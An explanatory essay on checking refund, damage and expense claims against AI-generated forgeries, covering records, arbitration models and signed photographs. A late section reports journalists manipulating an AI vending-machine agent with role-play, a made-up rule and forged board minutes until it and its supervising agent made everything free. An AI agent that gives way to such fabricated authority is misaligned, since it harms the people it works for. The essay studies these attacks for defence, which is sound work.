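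Comparing the picture with the real door would have been an unreliable test. Small (2026) wrote in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* that the two looked nothing alike, while The Daily Dot found the resemblance uncanny.

The restaurant had better information. By Hobart's account, his meal was already prepared when the replacement driver came for it, so it still reached him within the original delivery window. If the restaurant had to confirm each handover, software could have caught the fraud before he complained. Software could also have flagged that the trip took no time, though a driver could avoid that check by waiting twenty minutes before marking the order as delivered.

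Location data might not have helped. Hobart suspects that the cheat used a stolen account on a modified phone that reported a false position, and may not have been in the same city. He has not confirmed this, and drivers disagree about whether the app accepts stored pictures. Either way, a position sent by the driver's own phone is evidence the driver submitted, even if it looks like an outside record.

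DoorDash took Hobart's word over the driver's photograph, but trusting customers allows a different fraud, in which someone who received the food says it never came. Food On Demand's *DoorDash Tackles Delivery Fraud with New Updates* describes a check introduced in 2024 for customers who often report problems. They receive a four-digit code to give the driver at the door. A customer who has handed over the code can't easily deny meeting the driver, and a driver who never went there has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. However, drivers may still leave the food if a customer can't provide the code, and a dishonest driver could abuse that exception.

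### A cracked table in Manhattan

The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes a London academic who rented a flat in New York and left early because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then told Airbnb she had caused over £12,000 of damage. He sent pictures of a cracked coffee table and blamed her for a stained mattress and damage to a sofa, a television and several appliances.

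Airbnb reviewed the photographs and told her to pay £5,314. She appealed, pointing out that the damage to the table differed between two of the host's pictures. She also offered a witness who had been with her at checkout and would testify under oath. She said Airbnb ignored both. Five days after the newspaper asked about the case, Airbnb accepted her appeal and credited her £500. It later offered £854, and when she refused, it refunded the full £4,269 cost of her booking.

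Airbnb told the host that it could not verify his images, which does not mean that he forged them. He did not answer The Guardian's request for comment. But Airbnb had originally been willing to charge the guest thousands of pounds based on those images. She would have paid for the mistake, much as Chinese merchants pay for refunds that a platform approves.

An AI model could have compared the two pictures of the table for a few cents, but as with the crab videos, that check works only if the forger sends more than one picture. The host's reputation didn't help either, because Airbnb listed him as a "superhost", its label for experienced and highly rated hosts.

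If Airbnb stored photographs from check-in and checkout before any dispute began, the host could not alter the guest's pictures afterwards. But a guest who had cracked the table could still photograph only its good side. The next guest's check-in photographs would be better evidence, because that guest has nothing to gain from the earlier dispute and a good reason to record any damage, to avoid being blamed for it. If they show the same table without a crack, the host's claim is false. Airbnb would have to wait for the next guest to arrive, and the check would fail if the host had replaced the table in the meantime.

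### Receipts without payments

An expense receipt is easier to check, because most purchases leave a payment record, but employers have often looked only at the receipt. AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it caught in March 2025. By September, they made up about 14% of fraudulent documents, according to *Expenses fraud* (2025) from ICAEW, the British accountants' institute. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that their share had reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The 1,471 AI-generated receipts behind that figure came from 745 employees at 174 companies and totaled $148,143.

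These are shares of the fakes AppZen caught, so some of the rise may come from employees switching from templates to AI. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says fakes remain an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts. The AI-generated ones average about $100, compared with $182 for the older kind, and he believes employees choose amounts low enough for automatic approval. One person submitted 45 AI-generated receipts, averaging just under $50.

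Surveys suggest far more cheating. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026), 40% of 1,000 American employees said they had made a fake receipt with AI. Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) puts the figure at 8% among 8,000 employees in several countries. Both numbers are hard to rely on, because they differ fivefold and both companies sell expense software. AppZen's figures come to about four employees per company, so if Emburse's figure is even roughly right, AppZen misses nearly all the employees who fake receipts.

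Emburse's breakdown is more useful, because it shows which kinds of claim a card record can settle.

| What the employee did | American employees who admit it | Receipt | Card record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI to invent a purchase | 19% | Fake | No matching payment |
| Used AI to inflate a purchase | 15% | Fake | A smaller payment |
| Used AI to replace a lost receipt | 6% | Fake | A matching payment |
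| Passed off a personal purchase as a business one | 27% | Usually genuine | A matching payment |

A perfect image detector would flag the first three and pass the fourth. The card record exposes the first two and shows that the employee in the third did spend the money, so it can prevent false alarms as well as false acceptances. Neither check catches the fourth, because a payment to a restaurant doesn't show whether the other diner was a client.

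Matching receipts to card records won't become less effective as generated images improve. PYMNTS calls it the only defence left because a generated receipt contains nothing to detect, but the 1,471 that AppZen caught suggest that some can still be detected.

Tax records can also be used to check invoices. In Italy, businesses send each other invoices through a system that the tax authority runs, so an invented invoice has no matching record there. This works like the wage reports that Danish employers file and has a similar limit, because the record shows that a supplier issued an invoice but not that anyone delivered the goods.

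### Why a record raises the cost of forgery

When a payer compares evidence with a record, the fabrication cost has two parts:

**f = cost of the picture + cost of making the record agree**

For a few cents, an employee can use an image generator to fake a receipt for a $100 dinner that never happened, but creating a matching card payment means spending $100 at the restaurant. The reimbursement would only return that money, so the employee would gain nothing from the claim, even if the employer never audits anyone and imposes no penalty.

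But the second part can be much less than the payout. An employee could buy something for $100, claim the money back from his employer, then return the goods to the shop for a refund. The receipt and the payment would both be genuine, so the employer would also have to look for later refunds to catch him. A company card avoids this problem because the shop's refund goes back to the employer. Emburse recommends virtual company cards, where each card number can be tied to a particular purchase.

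A record also protects the payer better if the cheat can't see it. Hobart thinks the driver copied his front door from photographs of earlier deliveries, which DoorDash shows to drivers so that they know where to leave the food. If so, the driver faked the new photograph using the same ones that could have helped DoorDash check it.

### Duelling experts

Sometimes the only contrary information is another person's word, and the verifier has to decide between two parties who both want to win. *Dueling experts and imperfect verification* (Yee, 2008) models this situation as a judge hearing an expert for each side. Evidence is either good, meaning that it bears on the truth, or worthless. Each expert presents good evidence if it favours his side and worthless evidence if it doesn't. The experts therefore always contradict each other, but one of them always gives the judge whatever good evidence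 exists.

The judge may still fail to recognise good evidence. In Yee's model, the accuracy of verdicts depends on how persuasively experts can present such evidence and how well judges can tell it from bad. The probability that an expert has good evidence doesn't affect accuracy unless that probability is zero or one.

In a simplified version, suppose the judge accepts good evidence with probability *r* and mistakes bad evidence for good with probability *m*. She sides with the party whose evidence looks good, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If her two judgements are independent, then

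**chance of a correct verdict = ½ + (r − m) ÷ 2**

If she accepts 90% of good evidence and 10% of bad, she is right 90% of the time. If better forgeries lead her to accept 70% of bad evidence, she is right 60% of the time, and if she accepts 90% of it, she does no better than tossing a coin. Hearing both sides guarantees that the good evidence reaches her, but it doesn't help her identify it. If the London guest was telling the truth, Airbnb had the good evidence and failed to identify it.

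### How two exaggerations can cancel out

Disputes over an amount leave more room for compromise. *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2007) studies an arbiter who must set a sum that one party wants to be high and the other low. Both parties know the true figure, and each can misstate it at a cost that rises with the square of the distance from the truth, as in the theory of forged evidence.

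Suppose a guest really did $1,000 worth of damage. If only the host testifies, he exaggerates, and the arbiter subtracts the amount she expects him to have added. If both testify, she averages the two figures. Each party then has half as much influence on the result and so exaggerates half as much. In dollars, using the same measure *g* of how steeply the cost of forging climbs, the model gives:

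| | Host alone claims | Spent on forging | Both testify: host and guest claim | Spent on forging by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging is harder (*g* = 0.01) | $1,100 | $50 | $1,050 and $950 | $25 |
| Forging is easier (*g* = 0.001) | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 and $500 | $250 |

The arbiter arrives at $1,000 in every case. Hearing both sides halves the money wasted on forgery, but each party must spend time preparing even an honest case. Hearing both is worthwhile if that preparation costs each party less than $25 when forging is harder, or less than $250 when it is easier. Easier forgery therefore strengthens the case for hearing the guest, but it doesn't justify a hearing over a very small claim, such as one for an $8 cup.

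The arbiter gets the right answer only because she knows how easily each party can forge. Suppose the host has learned to use an image generator, so his *g* is 0.001, while the guest's is still 0.01. The arbiter believes both are 0.01. The host claims $1,500, the guest claims $950, and the arbiter awards $1,225. If she had heard only the host, he would have claimed $2,000 and she would have awarded $1,900. Emons and Fluet conjecture that an arbiter who is unsure of the parties' ability to falsify has more reason to hear both, and this example is consistent with that.

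When the second party can respond to the first, Emons and Fluet find an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, because any exaggeration by the first would provoke the second to exaggerate in the other direction. The equilibrium in which both exaggerate still exists, so letting the guest reply makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it.

A platform that only waits for objections may learn less. In a later version of the model, Emons and Fluet (2009) let the parties choose whether to testify. Each party testifies only when the facts strongly favour it, and the two never both testify. In practice, a guest may also be silent because she missed the email about the claim.

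### What helps the judge

All these models assume that people reason well about each other's motives. *Nothing But the Truth?*, by Boudreau and McCubbins, reports laboratory experiments with competing experts. The experts told the truth more often than game theory predicts, and often enough to improve jurors' decisions. Penalties for lying, or the threat of verification, helped even more. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, also by Boudreau and McCubbins, competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated jurors up to the level of sophisticated ones, but adding penalties or the threat of verification led to large improvements.

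A second witness can create such a threat. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) consider two experts who choose what to find out and then advise a decision-maker. Lying takes no effort and carries no direct penalty, but there is an equilibrium in which an expert does as well as if he could bind himself to report truthfully, because the decision-maker can compare his advice with the other's. This is encouraging when forgery is very easy, and it favours asking both the restaurant and the customer about a delivery, provided that they don't coordinate their answers.

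Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, model a judge who hears from an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. The more precise the judge's private information, the more likely she is to identify the expert and learn the truth. A rental platform that already holds check-in photographs should therefore learn more from hearing both host and guest than one with no evidence of its own.

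### How cheats get around the records

The customer's complaint exposed the fake poke-bowl delivery, but a customer who is part of the scheme won't complain. Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring with others to make the company pay for deliveries that never happened. A delivery code would not stop a driver and a customer who worked together, because the customer would give the driver the code. The restaurant could still contradict them, unless it was involved too. An additional record helps only if it comes from someone outside the scheme, whom the conspirators would then have to bribe or deceive.

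Stolen accounts cause a different problem, because their records describe someone other than the driver. The account Hobart suspects was stolen would have carried its real owner's identity check and work history. DoorDash (2024) announced that it would require more than 150,000 drivers a week to verify their identity again, and that its monthly removals of inauthentic accounts had doubled in a year. Eighteen months later, CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* (2026) still found food delivery drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts. Repeated checks work better against theft than against renting, because an owner who rents out his account can pass the check himself and then return the account to the renter.

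A cheat can also take over a source that the payer trusts. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) describes an Australian construction firm that paid an invoice for AU$900,000 that came from its supplier's real email address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. The sender's address would have passed a check, but calling a phone number already on file might have stopped the fraud. An AI verifier that searches for confirmation by itself faces a related danger, because people can plant false corroboration where it will look.

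### Honest people with nothing to show

Some events, like a cup cracking inside its parcel, leave no outside record. *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a guest who says a carpet was already damaged when he arrived but had no way to prove it. Another guest, who also had no record, was billed £195 for a hot tub she said she hadn't broken. The claim was dropped after she objected.

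Payers who treat a missing record as a sign of fraud put the heaviest burden on people who leave few records. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 expense claims, 50 of them false, and starts matching receipts with card payments. Of the 950 honest claims, 95 are for cash purchases. Once the cheats learn to say they paid cash too, about 34% of the 145 cash claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims. Refusing every cash claim would stop the 50 false ones but leave 95 honest ones unpaid. Company cards would help employees who lack a card of their own, but not those paying a taxi driver or market stall that takes only cash.

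Keeping more records also means that a theft can expose more people. Sharman (2026), in *DoorDash warns customers after hackers use AI tools to access personal data*, reports that a breach in November 2026 exposed customers' names and addresses, but not their passwords or payment details. Photographs of front doors and the insides of rented flats would be sensitive too. A payer can often check a claim with less data. To check a dinner receipt, an employer needs to know only whether a payment of that amount reached that restaurant on that day, and a bank could answer yes or no without sharing the rest of the employee's statement.

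## Signed photographs: proving where an image came from

Couriers and banks have no record of a cup cracking inside its parcel, but the buyer's camera could make one. Some phones and cameras now digitally sign a picture as they take it, so a shop can later check what kind of device produced the file and whether anyone has changed it. The check doesn't depend on how the picture looks, so better image generators don't weaken it the way they weaken detectors.

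### How a camera signs a picture

Many signing cameras follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard's signed records are called Content Credentials.

Suppose the buyer's phone supports the standard. It holds a *private key*, a number that should stay secret. When she photographs the cup, the phone computes a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, unlike the fingerprints that insurers use to match similar photographs, which change only slightly when a picture changes slightly. The phone then writes a record containing the hash, the type of camera and any use of AI, and uses the private key to compute a signature for that record. Only the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching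 *public key* can check it.

A forger could easily make his own pair of keys, so the phone also supplies a *certificate*, in which a trusted organisation vouches that the public key belongs to a genuine camera. C2PA (2025) uses the same kind of certificate that secures websites. If the buyer brightens the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed record of the edit.

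The shop's software should then make four checks:

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The file still produces the signed hash | Someone changed the picture after signing |
| The signature matches the public key | Someone altered the record, or signed it with another key |
| A trusted organisation issued the certificate | The key may belong to anyone |
| The certificate was valid and nobody has revoked it | A forger may have been able to use the key |

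C2PA says its design offers no protection against someone removing the whole record. A cheat whose image generator labels its output can therefore delete the label and submit an ordinary unsigned file.

### Who can sign in 2026

The current version of the standard, 2.4, dates from April 2026. In February, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, but that figure is a poor guide to how many claimants own a camera that signs. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photographs in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phones sign pictures too. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individual photographers with a paid licence. The service covers still photographs but not video.

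Support for reading the records is also growing. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes a feature on Android phones that shows a picture's attached history but does not determine whether the picture is real.

In September 2026, Apple (2026) introduced a different system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The user has to switch it on, and it works only with the main camera. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's operating system receives them. If the user wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check that signature, process the picture and sign the result with the same key for every customer.

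### Nikon's nine days

Nikon (2025) launched its Authenticity Service for the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. A photographer, Adam Horshack, then found that the camera could be made to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. In its notice, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon apologised but did not describe the flaw.

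Nikon later emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate all the certificates issued between the launch and the suspension, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon said that credentials on photographs customers had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Revocation invalidated honest photographers' signatures as well as any false ones. The flaw had been there since the launch, so nobody could separate genuine signatures from false ones by date. Revocation did not show that any particular photograph was fake, but someone who had signed a picture of storm damage and then repaired the roof could not retake it. She would have been no better off than a claimant with an unsigned photograph, and perhaps worse off if the insurer took the revoked certificate as a sign of fraud.

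Revocation did not reliably stop forgeries either. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reports that cameras already set up for signing kept signing until they reconnected to Nikon's online service. The usual verification tools accepted those signatures because they did not check for revocation by default.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. When they later tested an AI image that Horshack had signed with his camera, one of Adobe's tools reported a valid signature and another company's tool reported an invalid one, but neither reported the revocation. A shop using that Adobe tool would have accepted the forgery months after Nikon revoked the certificate. The service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

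### What a valid signature proves

If the key is secure and the verifier makes every check, a valid camera signature proves that a particular device recorded the file and that the protected parts have not changed since. It does not prove that the scene was real, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. It also does not prove that the damage shown justifies the claim. The broken cup may be a neighbour's, or the buyer may have broken it herself, as some buyers on Chinese platforms have done.

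A signature helps rule out edited pictures, which a random code in the parcel can't do. If the shop requires an unedited signed picture, a cheat can't add a crack with AI and submit the altered file directly.

When a photograph was taken can matter as much as what it shows. Suppose a driver dents her car on Monday, buys insurance on Tuesday and photographs the dent on Wednesday. Her signed photograph and its date are genuine, but they don't show that the damage happened before she was insured. The insurer would need a signed photograph from Tuesday showing the car undamaged.

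Apple's system gives an earliest and a latest possible time for each picture, because the phone collects signed timestamps from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after taking the picture. C2PA's timestamps are weaker. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced one without the verifier detecting it, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. They also changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, because Google leaves that part of the file unsigned. A photograph's time and location could decide whether an insurer has to pay.

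A valid signature can also fail verification later. An image from an Arizona government trial passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. This matters for insurance disputes, which can easily last a year.

### When the forger controls the key

A forger who steals a private key can sign anything until someone notices, revokes the certificate and gets verifiers to check for the revocation. He may not need to steal the key, though. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August 2026, included an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited Pixel photograph, made without extracting the key from the phone. The Pixel camera app had the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme.

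Breaking into a signing device takes skill, so the first forged signature may be expensive. But once someone sells or publishes a working method, the fabrication cost *f* can be very low for later forgers.

Signing earlier makes this harder. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes protecting the picture from the sensor to the signature, and Apple signs it inside the sensor. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls Apple's approach the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. He has worked on tools for trustworthy photography for over a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

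Apple also planned for failure, and *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its plan to revoke individual photographs or all those from one sensor. If someone breaks into one iPhone, other iPhone owners, unlike Nikon's customers, should therefore keep the proof of where their photographs came from. A flaw shared by every sensor would be much harder to contain.

### Photographs of screens

A cheat can also get a fake image signed without breaking the camera's security. He generates a picture of a broken cup, displays it on a good screen and photographs the screen with a signing phone. The signature is valid because the camera did record the light from the screen.

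*Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell original photographs from photographs of a television screen. The 43 university students in the test saw eight of each and knew what to look for, but they judged only 50.15% correctly, about the same as guessing.

If the trick takes the cheat five minutes and he values his time at $24 an hour, *f* rises by $2. For a $40 claim with no penalty, the audit rate needed to deter him falls only from 100% to 95%, so a signature he can get this way does little to replace audits.

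Liu and colleagues propose checking a picture against measured depth. Some phones have a sensor that measures the distance to each part of a scene, and software separately estimates from the picture what those distances should be. In a picture of a kitchen, the far wall should be metres behind the cup, so if the sensor finds that both are on the same flat surface, the software flags the picture.

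This worked much better on an iPhone 14 Pro than on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. Accuracy was 94.81% on the iPhone and 74.03% on the Samsung, with false-positive rates of 0.02% and 17.78%, respectively. The test included only 44 ordinary scenes, so the 0.02% must be a share of something smaller than whole scenes. An insurer can't tell from it how many honest claimants the check would flag.

The method also can't distinguish a flat subject, such as a wall, from a screen showing it, so it would be little use for a stained ceiling, an invoice or a receipt. A convincing three-dimensional model would fool it too.

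Sony says its cameras can verify that a subject was three-dimensional. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company checks for photographed screens, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) used inexpensive equipment to fool checks that rely on infrared depth sensors. They then built a check around a type of image sensor already common in phones. It caught every photographed screen or print in their tests and rejected no genuine picture, though they have yet to show how well it works against attackers who understand it.

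### Taking the picture inside the payer's app

An insurer can have customers take pictures inside its own app, without waiting for them to buy new phones. The app opens the camera, refuses stored files and sends each picture straight to the insurer, which then knows when the picture arrived and which claim it belongs to. A camera maker's signature doesn't link a picture to a claim. The app also avoids the screenshots and file compression that strip Content Credentials from pictures on their way to a payer.

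The app can set a task that the claimant couldn't predict, such as filming the cup from the left and then putting a spoon beside it. If the app chooses at random from 20 tasks, a cheat with one prepared clip has a 5% chance of having the right one. Moving the camera around the cup also helps, because a real cup's handle shifts against the background, while everything on a flat screen shifts together.

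These tasks work only while cheats can't generate a suitable video on demand. The app could set a time limit, but that would also reject honest people who are slow, have shaky hands or can't find the object they need. The claimant also controls the phone the app runs on. Chinese merchants have found that some cheats can feed the app a prepared video in place of the live camera image, so the app records the correct arrival time for false footage.

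Apple's method addresses the app's main weakness, because the sensor signs the pixels before other software can replace them. The app can connect the capture to a claim and ask for another view, but neither method can establish who broke the cup.

For small claims, asking for a signed photograph is practical mainly when the customer already has the app. Someone who bought the cup through a platform's app can take another picture in a minute, but few people would install an app for an $8 refund. Customers who have thrown the cup away can't take another picture of it.

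### Privacy

A signature can reveal more than a claimant or photographer wants to share. Nikon's records include the time and the camera used, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses such metadata as a new source of data to store and use. Apple objects that some other systems require photographers or institutions to vouch for pictures with their own credentials, which could endanger people working in war zones.

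Apple puts the same company signature on every finished picture, so that an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone. The anonymity still depends on Apple, because the company keeps a private record linking photographs to sensors. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, quotes Apple as saying it needs this record so that it can revoke them. Apple also says that the service holding the record never has access to the pictures, and that the public can't see the record. One of Schneier's readers worries that someone could deliberately compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple will revoke her evidence.

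C2PA's efforts to protect privacy have weakened some of its checks. The standard lets camera makers leave location data unprotected so that people can remove it later, which allowed Golaszewski and colleagues to change it. It also makes revocation checks optional, because asking a server about a certificate can reveal which picture someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer verifiers to download a list of revoked certificates and check it privately, but the standard forbids this. Apple's phones use lists stored on the device.

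A claimant has already given the insurer her name and address, so she has less need of anonymity than a photographer in a war zone. The insurer might want to know whether pictures for 40 supposedly unrelated claims came from one phone. Apple designed its system to hide this from outsiders.

### Requiring signatures or making them optional

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 claims for broken cups, of which 50 are false, and no cheat can supply a signed photograph. If the shop requires one, it stops all 50 false claims but also refuses every honest buyer who can't sign. Making signatures optional lets both those buyers and the cheats claim with unsigned photographs.

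| Honest buyers who can sign | Honest buyers refused if signing is required | Unsigned claims if signing is optional | Share of unsigned claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 760 | 810 | 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 525 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 145 | 34% |

If signing is optional and only 20% of honest buyers can sign, the shop learns almost nothing from a missing signature, which raises the chance that a claim is false only from 5% to about 6%. The shop saves a little work if it pays signed claims without an audit and audits 10% of the unsigned ones, because it then needs 81 audits per 1,000 claims instead of 100.

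As more buyers become able to sign their photos, a missing signature becomes stronger evidence of fraud. If each claim is for $40 and an audit costs $10, auditing every unsigned claim pays for itself once about 84% of honest buyers can sign. But finding 50 cheats would still mean auditing 150 honest buyers, mostly those who have older or cheaper phones or didn't know they had to switch signing on.

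The shop could instead let customers prove the claim another way, such as by returning the cup or taking a picture in its app. This is fairer than refusing everyone whose photograph is unsigned, as long as the alternative is no easier to cheat than a signed photograph.

Cheats would also adapt if signed claims received automatic refunds. Suppose one spends $1,500 on a signing phone and a good screen. At $40 a claim, he recovers the money with his 38th refund, and each later picture takes him a few minutes. The man in Hengshan who faked rotten fruit placed more than 100 orders. A shop that accepts signatures would still have to audit a random sample of signed claims by asking for the cup itself.

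## The newsroom vending machine: an AI agent that accepted forged documents

A short program can check the signature on a photograph, but someone has to read a letter or meeting minutes and decide whether to believe them. Payers can now give that job to an *AI agent*, a program built on a language model that can also act on its decisions, for example by changing a price or paying a refund. In November 2025, an AI agent began running a vending machine at The Wall Street Journal, and the journalists tried to trick it.

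### Talking the prices down to zero

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had earlier tried the idea in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, refused to supply harmful goods, but customers talked it into giving discounts and free items, and the shop lost money.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the newspaper's three weeks with its own Claudius, an AI agent that chose the machine's stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It started with $1,000. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen, and it had no locks or sensors, so Claudius had to rely on what people told it or entered on the screen. In the first version, a person had to approve each purchase.

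Claudius kept to its rules while only a few colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after more than 140 messages back and forth, it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told it to stop charging, citing a company rule he had made up, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

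Nobody had needed to forge a document so far.

### The board meeting that never happened

The second version used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could place orders of up to $80 without approval. A second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, had the job of supervising Claudius. For a while, Claudius again refused price cuts and special requests.

Long returned with a PDF that appeared to show the business was a Delaware company whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also produced minutes of an invented board meeting, which listed people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all sales for profit.

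Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Seymour told Claudius to accept nothing until one of four named colleagues had confirmed the meeting. Both agents were right, but after further discussion Seymour accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything in the machine was free again.

### Suspicion with nothing to settle it

Both agents had already recognised the forgery but had no outside record that could settle the matter, so better forgery detection would not have saved the business. Delaware's public register of companies could have exposed the PDF, but companies don't file their board minutes there. The most useful record would have been a short list of the people allowed to change prices, kept by Andon Labs where no customer could edit it.

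Seymour's own test was a poor substitute because its four names seem to have come from the forged minutes. One was Joanna Stern, the journalist running the experiment, and another was apparently Barry, who had already invented a rule. Any of the four could have confirmed the meeting as a joke.

The customers could also keep trying. If each message had an independent 1% chance of persuading the agent, at least one of 140 messages would succeed about 76% of the time, though the real chances are probably not independent. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. They also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. A payer could start every claim in a fresh conversation and limit the number of messages, although honest people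 with complicated claims would sometimes reach the limit too.

### A second reader of the same papers

A second AI model helps as a safeguard only if it catches forgeries that the first one misses. Suppose 1,000 claimants submit documents, 50 of which are forged. One model accepts 95% of the genuine documents and 30% of the forged ones. The payer then adds a second model and accepts only the documents that both models accept.

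| Readers | Forged documents accepted | Genuine documents accepted | Share of accepted documents that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 15 | 902.5 | 1.6% |
| Two models with independent mistakes | 4.5 | 857.4 | 0.5% |
| A model and a near copy, which accepts 95% of whatever the first accepted | 14.3 | 857.4 | 1.6% |

The near copy rejects as many honest claimants as the independent reader does but stops almost no forgeries. Its fraction in the odds formula from the broken-cup example is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

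Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase of the trial in the company's own offices, where Seymour also supervised Claudius. Seymour approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers and turned down more than 100. Some of the approved requests may have deserved it. Still, Anthropic concluded that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, and that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour's supervision.

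A second model from another company provides only limited help, because different models often accept the same fakes, as they did with the photograph of burnt toast. A second model helps more if it has different information. For example, it could have access to the list of authorised people but not to the claimant's messages.

### Using one forgery many times

When one model decides every claim, a forger who finds a document that works can use it again. Suppose a forged letter has a 10% chance of fooling the model and the same chance of fooling any one clerk, independently of the others. The forger tries different letters until one gets through, then sends it with 100 more claims of $40 each, changing only the names. He can expect about $400 if a different clerk reads each claim, but he gets $4,000 if the model reads them all and always gives the same answer. The gap would be smaller in practice,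 because a letter that fools one clerk is probably better than average and models don't always repeat their answers.

Similarly, in Anthropic's office, some customers talked Claudius into discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get their own prices reduced. In the newsroom, Barry's invented rule made the goods free for everyone. After the first phase, Anthropic warned that failures could spread if many agents rely on similar models and go wrong for similar reasons.

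A payer could assign claims at random among several models, so that a forgery designed to fool one of them works only part of the time. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists six language models across seven vending machines, with more than 500 users. Using several models would limit the damage only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Corroboration that the forger wrote

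An agent that searches for confirmation may find a page the forger planted. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) studies this problem in AI search engines, which answer questions by summarising web pages and citing them. Some site owners rewrite their pages to attract citations, and the rewrites tend to include invented details.

Xu and colleagues simulated five rounds between a site owner and a search engine. In each round, the owner's software rewrote its pages and the engine compared each new version with the old one. The engine then calculated

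**suspicion = match with known tricks × size of the rewrite − credit for supported facts**

and placed the least suspicious pages first. A rewrite earned credit, up to a cap, for each fact that was already in the old version and was now easier to find, such as the battery life of a pair of earphones. Phrases like "industry-leading" earned nothing.

On shopping questions, with a small Google model writing the answers, this scheme and three simpler defences had these effects on how prominently the engine cited the owner's pages:

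| Defence | Compared with rewritten pages and no defence | Compared with the original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for supported facts | −14.4% | +2.2% |
| Warning the model about suspicious pages | −2.7% | −2.0% |
| Removing suspicious pages | −50.2% | −50.8% |
| Deleting typical promotional phrases | +1.0% | 0.0% |

Removing suspicious pages cut the owner's visibility to about half of what it was before any rewriting, much as a strict refund rule hurts honest buyers. Xu and colleagues rank the defences by adding the reduction in the first column to the change in the second, which gives the credit scheme 16.6 points and the warning 0.7. But by their definitions, this sum is positive whenever the rewritten pages would have gained visibility with no defence, so it measures protection poorly. More direct evidence comes from an AI judge, which rated the factual accuracy of the rewritten pages,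 on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.82 under the credit scheme and 0.78 under the warning.

In another test, the owner also created a support page that backed up its invented claims. When the engine checked rewrites against that page instead of the old version, the owner earned almost no credit, but the engine missed a large share of the unsupported claims. The old version was a safer standard because the owner could no longer change it.

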